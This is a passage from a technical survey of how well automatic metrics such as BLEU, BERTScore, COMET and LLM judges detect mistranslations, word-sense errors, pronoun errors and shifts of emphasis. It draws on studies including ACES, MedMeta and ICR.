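The table covers metrics from 2022. When the team reran *ACES* on the metrics submitted in 2023, there was again no clear winner. The best metrics had improved on mistranslations. XCOMET-Ensemble got 83% of pairs right, and a reference-free version of MetricX-23 got 86%. But that version of MetricX got 44% right on added text, and 14% when the incorrect translation was in a similar but wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. On swaps such as Oslo and Zurich, reference-based metrics still averaged about 52%.

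The 2023 run also included a scorer that produced random numbers. It got 44% of mistranslation pairs right, rather than about half, because it sometimes produced ties. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge, got only 58%. Ties probably lowered its result too, because it often gives both translations the same round score.

The COMET-22 baseline that organisers ran in 2023 got 70% of mistranslations right, compared with 78% in 2022 when every pair had equal weight. On numbers, dates and names it got 56%, compared with 73%. Different runs may use different versions of the model, so a metric's name is not enough to predict its results.

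Moghe and colleagues also prompted an early GPT-3.5, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 3-billion-parameter model to score the translations directly. All three did worse than the word-overlap metrics, and without a reference they did worse than chance in every category. Because these models are early or small, the result has little bearing on current LLM judges. The LLM judge in the 2026 WMT results clearly outperformed chrF, BERTScore and COMET.

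The same article introduced Span-ACES, which tests whether a metric can mark the words that are wrong. The best metric had an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that Span-ACES labels only the inserted error, so a metric loses points for correctly marking another mistake in the same translation. The true figure is therefore probably higher. Still, locating errors is hard for both programs and people. In the 2025 WMT contest, the best automatic systems reached 9% to 13% on a similar measure and human annotators reached 47%, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

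### Damaging good texts

*ACES* tests whether a metric scores a good text above a bad one. A simpler test is to damage a good text and check whether its score falls. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for translations, summaries and open-ended text. For translation, the researchers used texts with two human translations, treating one as the reference and the other as the candidate. They damaged the candidate in 18 ways, including negating sentences, removing articles, replacing sentences with irrelevant ones and cutting off the end. A metric passed if its average score fell steadily as the damage increased.

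The metrics passed most tests. The notable failures were on texts with the end cut off or the sentences reordered. The table lists the versions of each metric that failed on at least one dataset.

| Metric | What it measures | Failed when the end was missing | Failed when sentences changed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | similarity of token embeddings | precision, F1 | none |
| ROUGE | word overlap | ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L | none |
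| BARTScore | how probable a language model finds the text | precision, F1, faithfulness | recall |
| COMET and PRISM | translation quality | reference-free versions | none |
| UniEval | answers to yes/no questions about quality | overall score | none |
| MAUVE | similarity between two collections of texts | GPT-2 version | GPT-2 and RoBERTa versions |

BERTScore failed on news summaries because cutting the end of a summary lowered recall but raised precision, so F1 did not fall. He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article tend to agree on the main news at the start and differ in the details at the end, so removing the details leaves a text that matches the reference more closely. They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. All the metrics passed this test on single-sentence translations, where the candidate and reference differed by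 only a few words.

BLEU passed every translation test by He et al. but got only 35% of the mistranslation pairs in *ACES* right. The results are compatible because the tests differ. He et al. compared a text with a damaged copy of itself, which nearly always shares fewer word sequences with the reference. *ACES* often compares a damaged text with a good text in different words. Passing He et al.'s tests therefore shows that an error lowers the score, but not that it lowers the score more than a harmless rewording does.

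*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, GO FIGURE, in which researchers inserted factual errors into reference summaries and checked whether the scores from ten metrics fell as errors increased. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L often failed this test, and sometimes gave the summary with more errors a higher score.

Gharsallah and colleagues built a similar test for answers to questions, with one faithful version of each answer and four progressively less accurate ones. One answer is a 76-word paragraph about Independence Day in the United States. In the worst version, the holiday is unofficial, the date is 5 August 1781, and the colonies free themselves from Spain. That version still has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.82 against the faithful one. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* treats a ROUGE-1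 score above 0.4 as close to the reference for summaries of long documents. That study also had clinicians check the notes for errors and judge the risk to patients.

### Medical conclusions from false evidence

The tests so far insert errors into finished texts. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, instead gave language models false evidence and scored the conclusions the models wrote. They collected 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Each model had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from its title and the abstracts of the studies it covered. In a second condition, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models wrote coherent but false conclusions based on the reversed claims.

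The researchers scored each conclusion against the published one with BERTScore. They also had a panel of three language models grade it from 0 to 5.

| Model | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, reversed evidence | Panel grade, correct evidence | Panel grade, reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
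| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

Five of the seven models got a slightly higher BERTScore with reversed evidence than with correct evidence, though the differences were no larger than the standard errors of about 0.01. BERTScore also gave almost the same scores to conclusions that the models wrote from the title alone, probably because all these texts name the same drugs, diseases and outcomes. When the evidence was reversed, the panel's grades fell by more than half, to below the grades for the title-only conclusions.

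The panel is only partly tested. Nine people with training in pharmacy, biology or health science graded conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses, and their grades correlated with the panel's at 0.65 to 0.81. But these checks covered only two of the models and none of the conclusions from reversed evidence. One of the three judges, o4-mini, also wrote some of the conclusions. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the large fall in grades, which occurred for every model.

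By contrast, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a clinical pilot study from December 2025, found that BERTScore correlated significantly better with expert ratings of medical summaries than LLM judges did. The judges found serious faults but often deducted points under the wrong criterion. However, experts rated most of the models highly for grammar and structure, so there was little difference in quality for any scorer to detect on those points. The result supports using BERTScore to compare summaries that are mostly sound, but it doesn't contradict *MedMeta*, where the conclusions being scored were the reverse of the truth.

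Results on errors in real output are closer to those of *MedMeta*. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports correlations between automatic scores and the errors that annotators marked in summaries of hotel descriptions. A useful metric should give lower scores to summaries with more errors, so the correlation should be strongly negative. For passages marked as incorrect, it was practically zero, between −0.02 and −0.05, for every version of ROUGE and BERTScore. The correlations were stronger, between −0.24 and −0.58, with a coarser measure of hallucination based on ratings by category. ROUGE and BERTScore may therefore carry some information about how unreliable a summary is overall, but almost none about whether it contains a wrong statement.

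Researchers still use these metrics on tasks where the error is a single wrong word. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tests whether language models can find and correct errors in clinical notes, and scores the corrected text by the average of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT. If the correct sentence is "Doctors started the patient on 5 mg of warfarin each evening" and the note says 50 mg, a system that copies the wrong dose matches ten of the eleven words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91. A correct paraphrase, "She began taking 5 mg of warfarin nightly", gets 0.42. The study separately measures whether each system detected that the note contained an error. This would catch a system that missed the error, but not one that flagged the right sentence and then wrote another wrong dose.

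## Can a metric tell which sense of a word is meant?

A *polysemous* word has several related senses. "Paper", for example, can mean a material, a newspaper or a research article. *Homonyms* are different words that are spelled the same, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Researchers who study metrics usually call both cases polysemy, because in both a program cannot tell the meaning from the spelling alone.

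Some ordinary words have dozens of senses. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how people and language models represent concepts, counted the senses that WordNet lists for the words in its experiments. Most had one or two, but "running" had 52, and "saw" and "block" had 28 each.

### When the wrong sense earns credit

If the reference is the recipe instruction "add the stock to the pan", METEOR counts both "broth" and "inventory" as matches for "stock". WordNet puts "stock" in one group of synonyms with "broth" and in another with "inventory", and METEOR matches any two words that share a group.

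| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| add the broth to the pan | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| add the inventory to the pan | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| add the stock to the portfolio | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| pour the broth into the saucepan | 0.33 | 0.43 |

METEOR gives the candidates with "inventory" and "broth" the same score, 0.998, which an exact copy of the reference would also get. BLEU also scores the two candidates the same. Without smoothing, both get zero, because changing the third word leaves no run of four words that matches the reference.

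The sentence about a portfolio uses the reference's word "stock" in the sense of shares, but overlap metrics count the word as a full match. The last candidate is a usable paraphrase but scores lowest on both metrics, even though METEOR matches "broth" with "stock".

Apidianaki and Marie (2015), in *METEOR-WSD*, tried to improve METEOR's synonym matching. They ran a tool that assigns a sense to each word in the reference, then let METEOR match only synonyms that belong to that sense. In one example, this filter stopped METEOR from matching "sound" with "voice". In another, the tool wrongly chose a sense related to transport, which blocked a correct match between "carrying" and "conducting". METEOR recovered that match only through its separate table of paraphrases.

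Apidianaki and Marie tested the filter on news translated into English from five languages. With the paraphrase table switched on, METEOR's agreement with human ratings rose for four languages, by 0.004 at most, and fell by 0.004 for Czech. With the table off, agreement fell for four of the five. They conclude that choosing a sense helps, but such small and uneven changes are weak evidence. They hadn't re-tuned METEOR's weights after adding the filter, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Wrong-sense matches may also be rare in news translation, in which case even a perfect filter would barely change the average.

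Metrics that use embeddings or training also give less credit for the right sense when its wording differs from the reference. *ACES* includes real cases in which a translation program rendered an expression word by word, such as "dragon flies" as "Drachenfliegen", which is German for hang-gliding. *ACES* corrects this once to "Libellen", the word in the reference, and once to "Wasserjungfern", a synonym. Across such cases, reference-based metrics scored the corrected translation above the word-by-word one about 16 percentage points less often when the correction used the synonym, while reference-free metrics did so about 6 points more often.

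### When the reference is ambiguous

The sense of "stock" is clear in "add the stock to the pan", but some references leave the sense of a word open, and only the source can settle it. In one *ACES* example, the German source is "Was heisst 'Brühe'?", which asks the meaning of a word for broth. The reference is "What does 'stock' mean?" The good translation asks about "vegetable stock" and the incorrect one about "penny stock". Both add one word to the reference, so the reference gives no reason to prefer either.

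The team built these pairs from German and Russian words whose English translation is ambiguous. A program suggested the extra words, such as "vegetable" and "penny", and the team checked them by hand and replaced any that did not make the intended sense clear. They always used the short question "What does X mean?" because a fuller English sentence might have revealed that sense. The correct sense is the word's more frequent one in 471 pairs and a rarer one in another 471.

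A second set uses the English word "since", which can mean "from the time that" or "because". French and German use different words for the two meanings. In one example, the reference says nobody has tested the air in a building "since we were elected". The French source has "depuis", which refers to time, so "from the time we were elected" is right and "because we were elected" is wrong. The set has 106 pairs for each meaning.

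The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric scored the good translation higher.

| Metric | Type | Frequent sense | Rare sense | "Since" as time | "Since" as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | reference-based | 61 | 39 | 72 | 28 |
| COMET-22 | reference-based, also uses the source | 78 | 52 | 90 | 29 |
| COMET-QE | reference-free | 62 | 40 | 99 | 0 |
| KG-BERTScore | reference-free | 65 | 54 | 92 | 73 |
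| Cross-QE | reference-free | 88 | 68 | 92 | 60 |
| COMETKiwi | reference-free | 82 | 68 | 97 | 38 |

BERTScore doesn't receive the source, so it gives "penny stock" the same score whether the German word means broth or shares. Its results for the two senses add up to 100% in both tests, so any gain on one sense is a loss on the other. COMET-22 does receive the source, but does little better than chance on rare senses.

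Reference-free metrics did better overall, but a metric with access to the source does not necessarily use it. COMET-QE compares the candidate only with the source, yet it scored the time reading of "since" higher in almost every pair, including every pair where the source meant "because". Even COMETKiwi, the best metric across all the ambiguity sets combined, got only 38% of the causal pairs right.

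Most metrics therefore have a default reading, most clearly in a test set about gender. In "The manager fired the baker", the English noun does not show whether the baker is a man or a woman, but the German "Bäckerin" does. The two candidate translations in each pair add "female" or "male". COMET-22 got at least 97% of the pairs right when the person was a woman. When the person was a man, it got 69% right if the job was stereotypically male and 19% if it was not. BERTScore did better on men, with 60% to 81% right, compared with 19% to 39% for women. COMETKiwi got about 90% or more right in all four combinations of gender and job stereotype.

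The team ran another test of whether metrics use the source. Some pairs explain that a house was cooler than an apartment because either the apartment or the house had a broken air conditioner. The reference omits the reason, and the team scored the pairs once with the reason in the source and once without it. Adding it raised COMETKiwi's result by 17 percentage points and COMET-22's by about 10. No other reference-based metric gained more than 3 points.

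The "What does X mean?" questions are artificial, since a real reference sentence usually makes the sense of a noun clear. The sets about "since" and gender are closer to everyday translation, where English often leaves out information that the source states.

### Translation programs have similar defaults

The preference for frequent senses matters more if translation programs also have it, because the metric will then tend to miss the errors that the programs tend to make. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) uses the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" to show how such errors arise. Google Translate at the time rendered "spring" as "Quelle", the German word for a source of water, but translated the sentence correctly when "hot" was removed. In the training data, "hot"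 often occurs near "spring" in the sense of water.

One study measured how strongly the words around an ambiguous noun favoured each of its senses in the training data, then used this to predict the errors of English-to-German translation models. The best type of model chose the right sense in up to 96% of randomly selected sentences, but in only 77% to 82% of the 3,000 sentences where the surrounding words pointed most strongly to a wrong sense. This difficult group overlapped by 64% to 73% with the sentences that had the rarest senses, so the frequency of a sense explains part of the effect.

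Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2020, and none of these studies tested whether metrics and translation programs make mistakes on the same sentences. It is still plausible that they do, because many trained metrics start from language models that learned from the same kind of text as translation programs.

### What context-dependent embeddings solve

Early embedding methods such as Word2Vec give each word one fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. Suppose that financial texts pull the embedding of "bank" towards (1, 0), texts about rivers pull it towards (0, 1), and the model ends up with the average. If both uses are equally common, the result is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with either direction. If nine uses in ten are financial, the result is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the financial direction but only 0.11 with the river direction, so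 the embedding barely reflects the rarer sense. Because "bank" always has the same embedding, any two uses of it have a cosine of exactly 1, even when their senses differ.

A contextual model starts from the same fixed embedding but changes it, layer by layer, according to the surrounding words. "Stock" in a recipe and "stock" in a portfolio therefore get different embeddings, and BERTScore can give less than full credit for matching them. In a good metric, the reduction is large enough that "stock" in a recipe matches "broth" better than it matches "stock" in a portfolio.

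Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, made this comparison inside nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled the sense of each word, and chose pairs of senses that are far apart in meaning. They measured how similar the models' neuron activity was for four kinds of sentence pair. Similarity was highest for the same word in the same sense and lowest for different words with different senses. In every model, it was higher for the same word in different senses than for different words with the same sense. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosines for these two kinds of pair were 0.117 and 0.076 respectively.

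To track how this changes inside a model, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) ÷ (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

A positive R means that sharing a word contributes more to similarity than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the later layers do more to separate the senses. But R stayed above zero at every layer of every model.

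These figures describe neurons within each layer, so they don't apply directly to BERTScore, which uses the layer's output. But Ait Hou and Hwa note that two studies from 2019 had already found the same order in the outputs, with contextual embeddings grouping first by word and then by sense.

The model's numbers still contain information about word senses. The Word-in-Context test, a common benchmark, measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. A developer can train a small classifier for such a task, which learns which of the model's numbers are informative. In a related test on 20 ambiguous words, Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense from GPT-2's neurons. The classifiers reached 88.3%, and 89.8% when they used only the quarter of the neurons that differed most between senses.

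Cosine similarity has no training step to give the informative numbers in an embedding more weight, so a few of them have little influence on the result. Fewer than 1% of the neurons responded very differently to two senses of a word. A cosine can miss a "not" for much the same reason. One possible remedy is to remove the directions that reflect word form. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the effect of word form was concentrated in a few directions. Removing 20 of them, at most 1% of the total, reduced the gap between the two middle conditions by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. They did not test whether a metric built this way would agree better with human ratings.

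### Trained metrics and unfamiliar senses

Classical Chinese is a hard test for trained metrics, because many characters have acquired new meanings and none of these metrics were trained on ratings of Classical Chinese translations. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, asked experts to review 150 passages translated by language models and list the errors that could mislead a scholar. One of the eight kinds of error is giving a character its modern meaning. In their example, a man turns someone down "looking very serious", which the altered version changes to "looking very colorful".

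They then took translations by GPT-4o mini and inserted one error at a time, mostly with the help of a language model. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed on 67% of cases. The team kept only the pairs that clearly contained the intended error and no other change. This left 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with a harmless change, such as adding a name in Chinese characters. The references were nineteenth-century translations by James Legge.

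Every metric scored the original translation above an unrelated one and above a version with its words shuffled. But on modern senses, only the reference-based version of MetricX-24 reliably lowered its score for the error. BLEU, chrF, COMET, XCOMET and the LLM judge GEMBA did not. The two candidates differ only in the error, so this is an easy test, which makes the result severe.

Metrics do better when the reference shows the intended sense and the candidate uses the same word for it. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) studied translations from Mandarin in which the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning. The researchers scored each output against two references that differed only in whether they translated this word with its usual meaning or its new one. For every wording of the prompt, average COMET and chrF++ scores were higher against the reference with the new meaning,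 which agreed with the main finding that the models often adopted that meaning. The same translation can therefore score higher or lower depending on which sense the reference uses.

The researchers used these scores only to supplement their main measure, which checked whether the output contained the expected translation of the word. *DMDTEval* (2025), a test of translation in several subject areas, similarly reports BLEU and COMET but adds *disambiguation accuracy*, the share of ambiguous words in the test that are translated in the right sense. In a science text, for example, the Chinese for "power" should be the word for energy, not the word for authority. Such measures are narrow and need a list of ambiguous words in advance, but a wrong sense lowers the score even if the rest of the translation is good.

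### Meaning that depends on the rest of the text

A pronoun means little until the reader knows what it refers to. In German it must also agree with the noun's gender, which makes errors easier to test. One *ACES* source sentence is "I have a shopping bag; it is red." The reference uses "Einkaufstüte", a feminine noun, with "sie". The good translation uses "Einkaufsbeutel", a masculine noun for the same thing, with "er". The incorrect translation uses "Einkaufsbeutel" with "sie".

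The incorrect translation uses the same pronoun as the reference, so ROUGE-1 gives it 0.71 and the good translation 0.57. To score this pair correctly, a metric has to compare the pronoun with the noun in the candidate itself.

The team built the pronoun pairs from English-to-German translations in which annotators had judged the pronoun correct, then replaced or deleted it. They grouped these pairs with two other sets. One tests the word "while", which can express a contrast or refer to time. The French source is just as ambiguous, unlike in the "since" set, so a reader can infer the meaning only from the rest of the sentence. The other tests pronouns whose meaning a reader works out by common sense. For example, if a fish tank took longer to clean than a dog cage "because it was dirtier", "it" must be the tank.

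*ACES* reports one average for the whole group of 3,698 pairs. BLEU got 48% right, chrF 70%, BERTScore 78%, COMET-22 84% and COMETKiwi 87%. These are among the best results for mistranslations, but HWTSC-TLM, a language model that scores the translation without the source or the reference translation, reached 88%. This is enough for the shopping bag because the mismatch is visible within the German sentence. Other pairs contain plain grammatical errors, such as "Er regnet" ("he is raining") for "It is raining", or a sentence with its pronoun missing. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that a metric can follow a reference across a longer text.

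Some of the labels are also open to question. In a reference sentence about debt, one group of countries grew by 8% "while" another's debt rose by 152%. *ACES* treats "when" as the right reading and "whereas" as the wrong one, although most readers would probably see a contrast. The labels come from a collection of European Parliament speeches in which a program marked the sense of each connecting word.

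The meaning of an idiom also can't be worked out from its individual words. The German "ich verstand nur Bahnhof" literally means "I only understood train station", but German speakers use it to say that something made no sense. In *ACES*, the reference translation is "I did not understand them", the good translation has "it was all Greek to me", and the incorrect one has "I only understood train station". In this clause, the incorrect translation shares at least the word "I" with the reference, while the good one shares no words with it. *ACES* includes 102 such handwritten sentence pairs, but it combines their results with those for many other kinds of mistranslation, so it does not show how well any metric handles idioms.

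### Scoring more than one sentence at a time

Most metrics score a text segment by segment and average the results, which hides any error that depends on an earlier segment. Suppose a system translates "I have a shopping bag. It is red." into German and uses a masculine noun for the bag. Its second sentence should then be "Er ist rot". The reference uses a feminine noun, so its second sentence is "Sie ist rot". When the second sentence is scored alone, the wrong "Sie ist rot" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score and the correct "Er ist rot" gets 0.67.

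A *document-level metric* scores a longer passage or uses the surrounding sentences as context. Popescu-Belis (2019) reviews translation research in *Context in Neural Machine Translation* and names two decisions that wider context can improve: choosing a word based on the document's topic, and choosing a pronoun based on the noun it refers to. A metric needs the same information to evaluate these decisions.

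Longer input helps only if the metric can connect the sentences. It makes ROUGE-1 less sensitive, because one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text. BERTScore's language model can take an earlier noun into account when it embeds a pronoun, but the resulting difference also affects the score less in a longer text. An LLM judge has the best chance of catching a wrong pronoun, because it can list it as a separate error.

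Kimura and Suzuki (2026), in *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, measured how wider context affects such a judge. Speech in comics omits many subjects and objects, and the drawings often show who is speaking or what they mean. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the Japanese text and English translation of a whole page and listed the errors. The researchers then repeated this with an image of the page.

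The test used 75 faulty translations that contradict the drawings. In one, a doctor looking at a patient says "my beard" instead of "his beard". The judge identified the intended error in 57.9% of cases with text alone and in 81.6% with the page image. With a blank image and instructions to use the picture, it identified 52.0%, so the gain came from the content of the drawings. Two other models also improved with the image and the instructions, GPT-5.4 mini from 24.8% to 30.7% and Qwen3-VL from about 46% to 59.2%.

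Kimura and Suzuki kept only 75 of more than 900 attempts because they wanted errors that nobody could identify with certainty without the images. The text-only judge still found over half of them, which suggests that the dialogue on the rest of the page often reveals the meaning. The result is less clear for translations without planted errors. Six annotators compared the judge's lists of errors with and without images for 40 pages of the official translation, and they had no consistent preference. The study used only one volume of one manga and relied on another language model to decide whether the judge had found the intended error. It could not measure how many of the extra errors reported by the judge were false alarms.

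### "Nevermore" and the ICR score

Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, argue that automatic similarity metrics often treat a word as having one fixed meaning, so a high score may hide a change of meaning. They draw on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a word and the concept it stands for. Their example is Edgar Allan Poe's poem *The Raven*, in which a bird repeatedly answers a grieving man with the single word "Nevermore". In one stanza, they say, the word means that a lover will not see his lost love again, and in others it concerns comfort or endless despair. They accept that contextual embeddings reduce this problem, but say that these embeddings still rest on statistical patterns and not on human experience.

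The poem is a better example of dependence on context than of polysemy. "Nevermore" arguably means "never again" every time, and only the question it answers changes. A metric that scored the line alone could not take that question into account, even if it identified word senses perfectly, so the point about scoring isolated sentences still holds.

Their alternative, the *Inductive Conceptual Rating* (ICR), relies on human readers and has four steps:

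1. Several researchers read all the original texts and agree on the main themes. This human analysis is the baseline.
2. Researchers list the concepts in the baseline and, separately, those in the machine's summary, without deciding on the categories in advance.
3. They compare the two lists and mark each concept as shared, missing from the summary, or added by it.
4. They calculate a score from 0 to 1.

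The formula is the usual one for accuracy:

ICR = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + FP + TN + FN)

TP is the number of concepts the summary shares with the reference, FP the number it adds and FN the number it misses. TN would count concepts absent from both, but it is zero in the paper's worked examples. The formula then becomes the Jaccard score, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, with concepts in place of words. ICR therefore still measures overlap with a reference, but people do the matching, so they can match "broth" with "stock" without also matching "inventory".

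In one example, the baseline has four concepts about climate change. The summary includes three of them, misses one and adds a false claim about carbon taxes. The omission and the false claim both lower ICR, which is 3/5, or 0.6. Perez and colleagues interpret this as 60% of the summary's concepts agreeing with the baseline and 40% being unsupported or misleading, but three of the summary's four concepts agree and one is unsupported.

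The researchers tested the score on five sets of survey comments about work, each with 50 to 800 comments. Human analysts and two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro, summarised every set as exactly three themes. The researchers ran each model ten times per set and used its most frequent output. The table gives the ICR scores.

| Comments | Human analysts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nova Pro |
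|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The models scored high on cosine similarity and BERTScore throughout. With 100 comments, Sonnet scored 0.89 on cosine similarity and 0.91 on BERTScore F1, higher than the human summary on both, but its ICR was 0.35. Perez and colleagues conclude that the models match content well but often fail to match meaning.

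This contrast is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's method section, the similarity metrics compared each summary with the original comments, while ICR compared it with the human analysts' themes. A summary could stay close to the comments and still choose different themes from the analysts. The 0.91 is also less impressive than it sounds, since BERTScore can score unrelated texts above 0.8.

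The human scores are not a fair standard either, because the analysts' own work served as the baseline, which almost guaranteed a score near 1. Two careful teams reducing 800 comments to three themes might well choose different ones. Without a second, independent human summary, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.93 and 0.65 reflects lost meaning and how much reflects a reasonable choice of different themes.

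The best evidence against the similarity metrics is that they sometimes ranked the models the wrong way round. With 100 and 400 comments, Sonnet had the higher similarity scores but Nova Pro had the higher ICR. However, this evidence comes from only two models from 2024 and one survey question. The data also give little support to the paper's suggestion that the models improve as the number of comments grows. Sonnet scored higher with 50 comments than with 800, and Nova Pro's scores rose and fell from one set to the next.

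No word in the test material changes its sense, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about "Nevermore". Evidence for that argument comes from contrast pairs such as "vegetable stock" and "penny stock", where "stock" differs only in sense.

Perez and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the single survey question and the dependence on one human interpretation. They also point out that ICR records only whether a concept is present. One of their examples is a summary that says too much about careers and too little about personal well-being and family. The formula deducts nothing from such a summary if it mentions all three topics, however briefly.

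## Can a metric notice that the emphasis has changed?

A summary can mention every topic in its reference and still get the emphasis wrong, as Perez and colleagues' example about careers and family shows. Emphasis as a whole is hard to measure, but researchers can test four parts of it separately: which points a text includes, which come first, how strongly its claims are worded, and how broad those claims are.

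### Leaving out the main point

Suppose a reference about a drug trial contains 20 facts and a metric gives them equal weight. A candidate that includes 19 has a recall of 0.95, whether the missing fact is the trial's main finding or the city where it took place.

Word-overlap metrics give more weight to facts that take more words to state. In a 100-word reference, the finding "the drug did not work" takes five words, while a description of the hospitals might take 20. If none of these words appear elsewhere in the text, leaving out the finding lowers ROUGE-1 recall from 1 to 0.95, and leaving out the hospitals lowers it to 0.80. BERTScore's recall falls less, because each missing token still gets partial credit for its nearest match.

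Trained metrics could do better, since a translator using MQM can mark a missing main clause as a major error and a missing aside as a minor one. *ACES* doesn't show whether the metrics have learned this, because a program chose at random which phrases to delete. On average, the metrics scored the complete translation higher than the one with missing text in about 86% of pairs. In one example, deleting "to interesting cities on the Danube" from a list of holiday ideas leaves "a cruise or boat ride along the Erie Canal", which puts the cruise in New York State.

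Language models sometimes leave out the main point of what they summarize. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked AI systems to summarize short videos of a car accident, and most of the summaries omitted the central event. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes one of the videos, a 25-second animation made with the Grand Theft Auto V game engine. A red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The pedestrian falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. Two consumer AI systems wrote 20 summaries of this clip and a near-identical one, and 19 did not mention the collision.

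To test how summaries affect memory, the researchers also had participants watch a video of the accident, read an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary, and take a memory test. Accuracy on the test was 84% after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one (Neuroscience News, *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory*, 2026). Khusainov (2026), in a Russian-language report on the study, adds that the effect held whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the text. The misleading summaries got a detail wrong, so the results don't directly show how leaving out the collision would affect memory. But they do suggest that a common safeguard, having a witness to the event check the summary, is less reliable than it seems.

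Sim and colleagues measured summaries and readers, and did not test any metric. Their result matters for metrics because a score that weights all facts equally would fall only slightly when a summary omits the collision. The description of the clip contains about eight facts, including the car's colour. A summary that leaves out only the collision has a recall of 7/8, or 0.88, the same as one that leaves out only the colour. If a developer used one of the 19 faulty summaries as the reference, the one summary that mentioned the collision would score lower for including it.

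### Changing the order

The reference "The inspectors passed the bridge, though they found rust on one beam" puts the good news in the main clause. The table shows scores for two candidates against this reference, ignoring punctuation. The ROUGE scores are F1.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectors found rust on one beam, though they passed the bridge | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
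| The bridge passed inspection despite rust on one beam | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

Every metric scores the rearranged sentence, which reverses the emphasis, above the short paraphrase, which keeps it. The margin is small for ROUGE-L, which matches words in order but allows gaps between them.

Moving whole sentences lowers the scores even less. A summary with five sentences and 100 words has 99 pairs of neighbouring words. If the first and last sentences change places, ROUGE-1 stays at 1. ROUGE-2 loses only the two pairs that crossed from the first sentence to the second and from the fourth to the fifth, so it falls to 97/99, or 0.98. In a news summary, this swap could move the main event to the end.

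BERTScore can detect a change in order only through its embeddings. It passed He and colleagues' test of reordered sentences, but that test included no paraphrases. Trained translation metrics have probably learned little about order, because translators mostly keep the order of the source, so raters see few rearranged texts.

A fixed penalty for reordering would not solve the problem, because two sentences about unrelated facts can often change places without affecting the reader. The metric would need a way to identify which sentence carries the main point.

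### Making a claim stronger

*ACES* has a set of translation pairs for *linguistic modality*, which is how certain or necessary something is said to be. The pairs come from German sentences that contain a modal verb and whose English references use "must", "may", "might" or "could". In one example, the reference is "With this arrangement in place, this freedom might end". The two translations are identical except that the good one ends with "this freedom could end" and the incorrect one with "this freedom will end".

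The team made the good translations with Google Translate and corrected the modal verb by hand where necessary. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent, and left out sentences where "may" gives permission. In some of the incorrect translations, they deleted the modal verb instead of replacing it.

Neither "could" nor "will" appears in the example's reference, so both translations get a ROUGE-1 score of 0.53, a tie that *ACES* counts as a failure. If a translation dropped the verb and ended with "this freedom end", its score would rise to 0.56, because it would have one fewer unmatched word. An embedding metric can rank the translations correctly only if it places "could" closer to "might" than it places "will". All three verbs fit in the same position in a sentence, so the difference in distance may be small.

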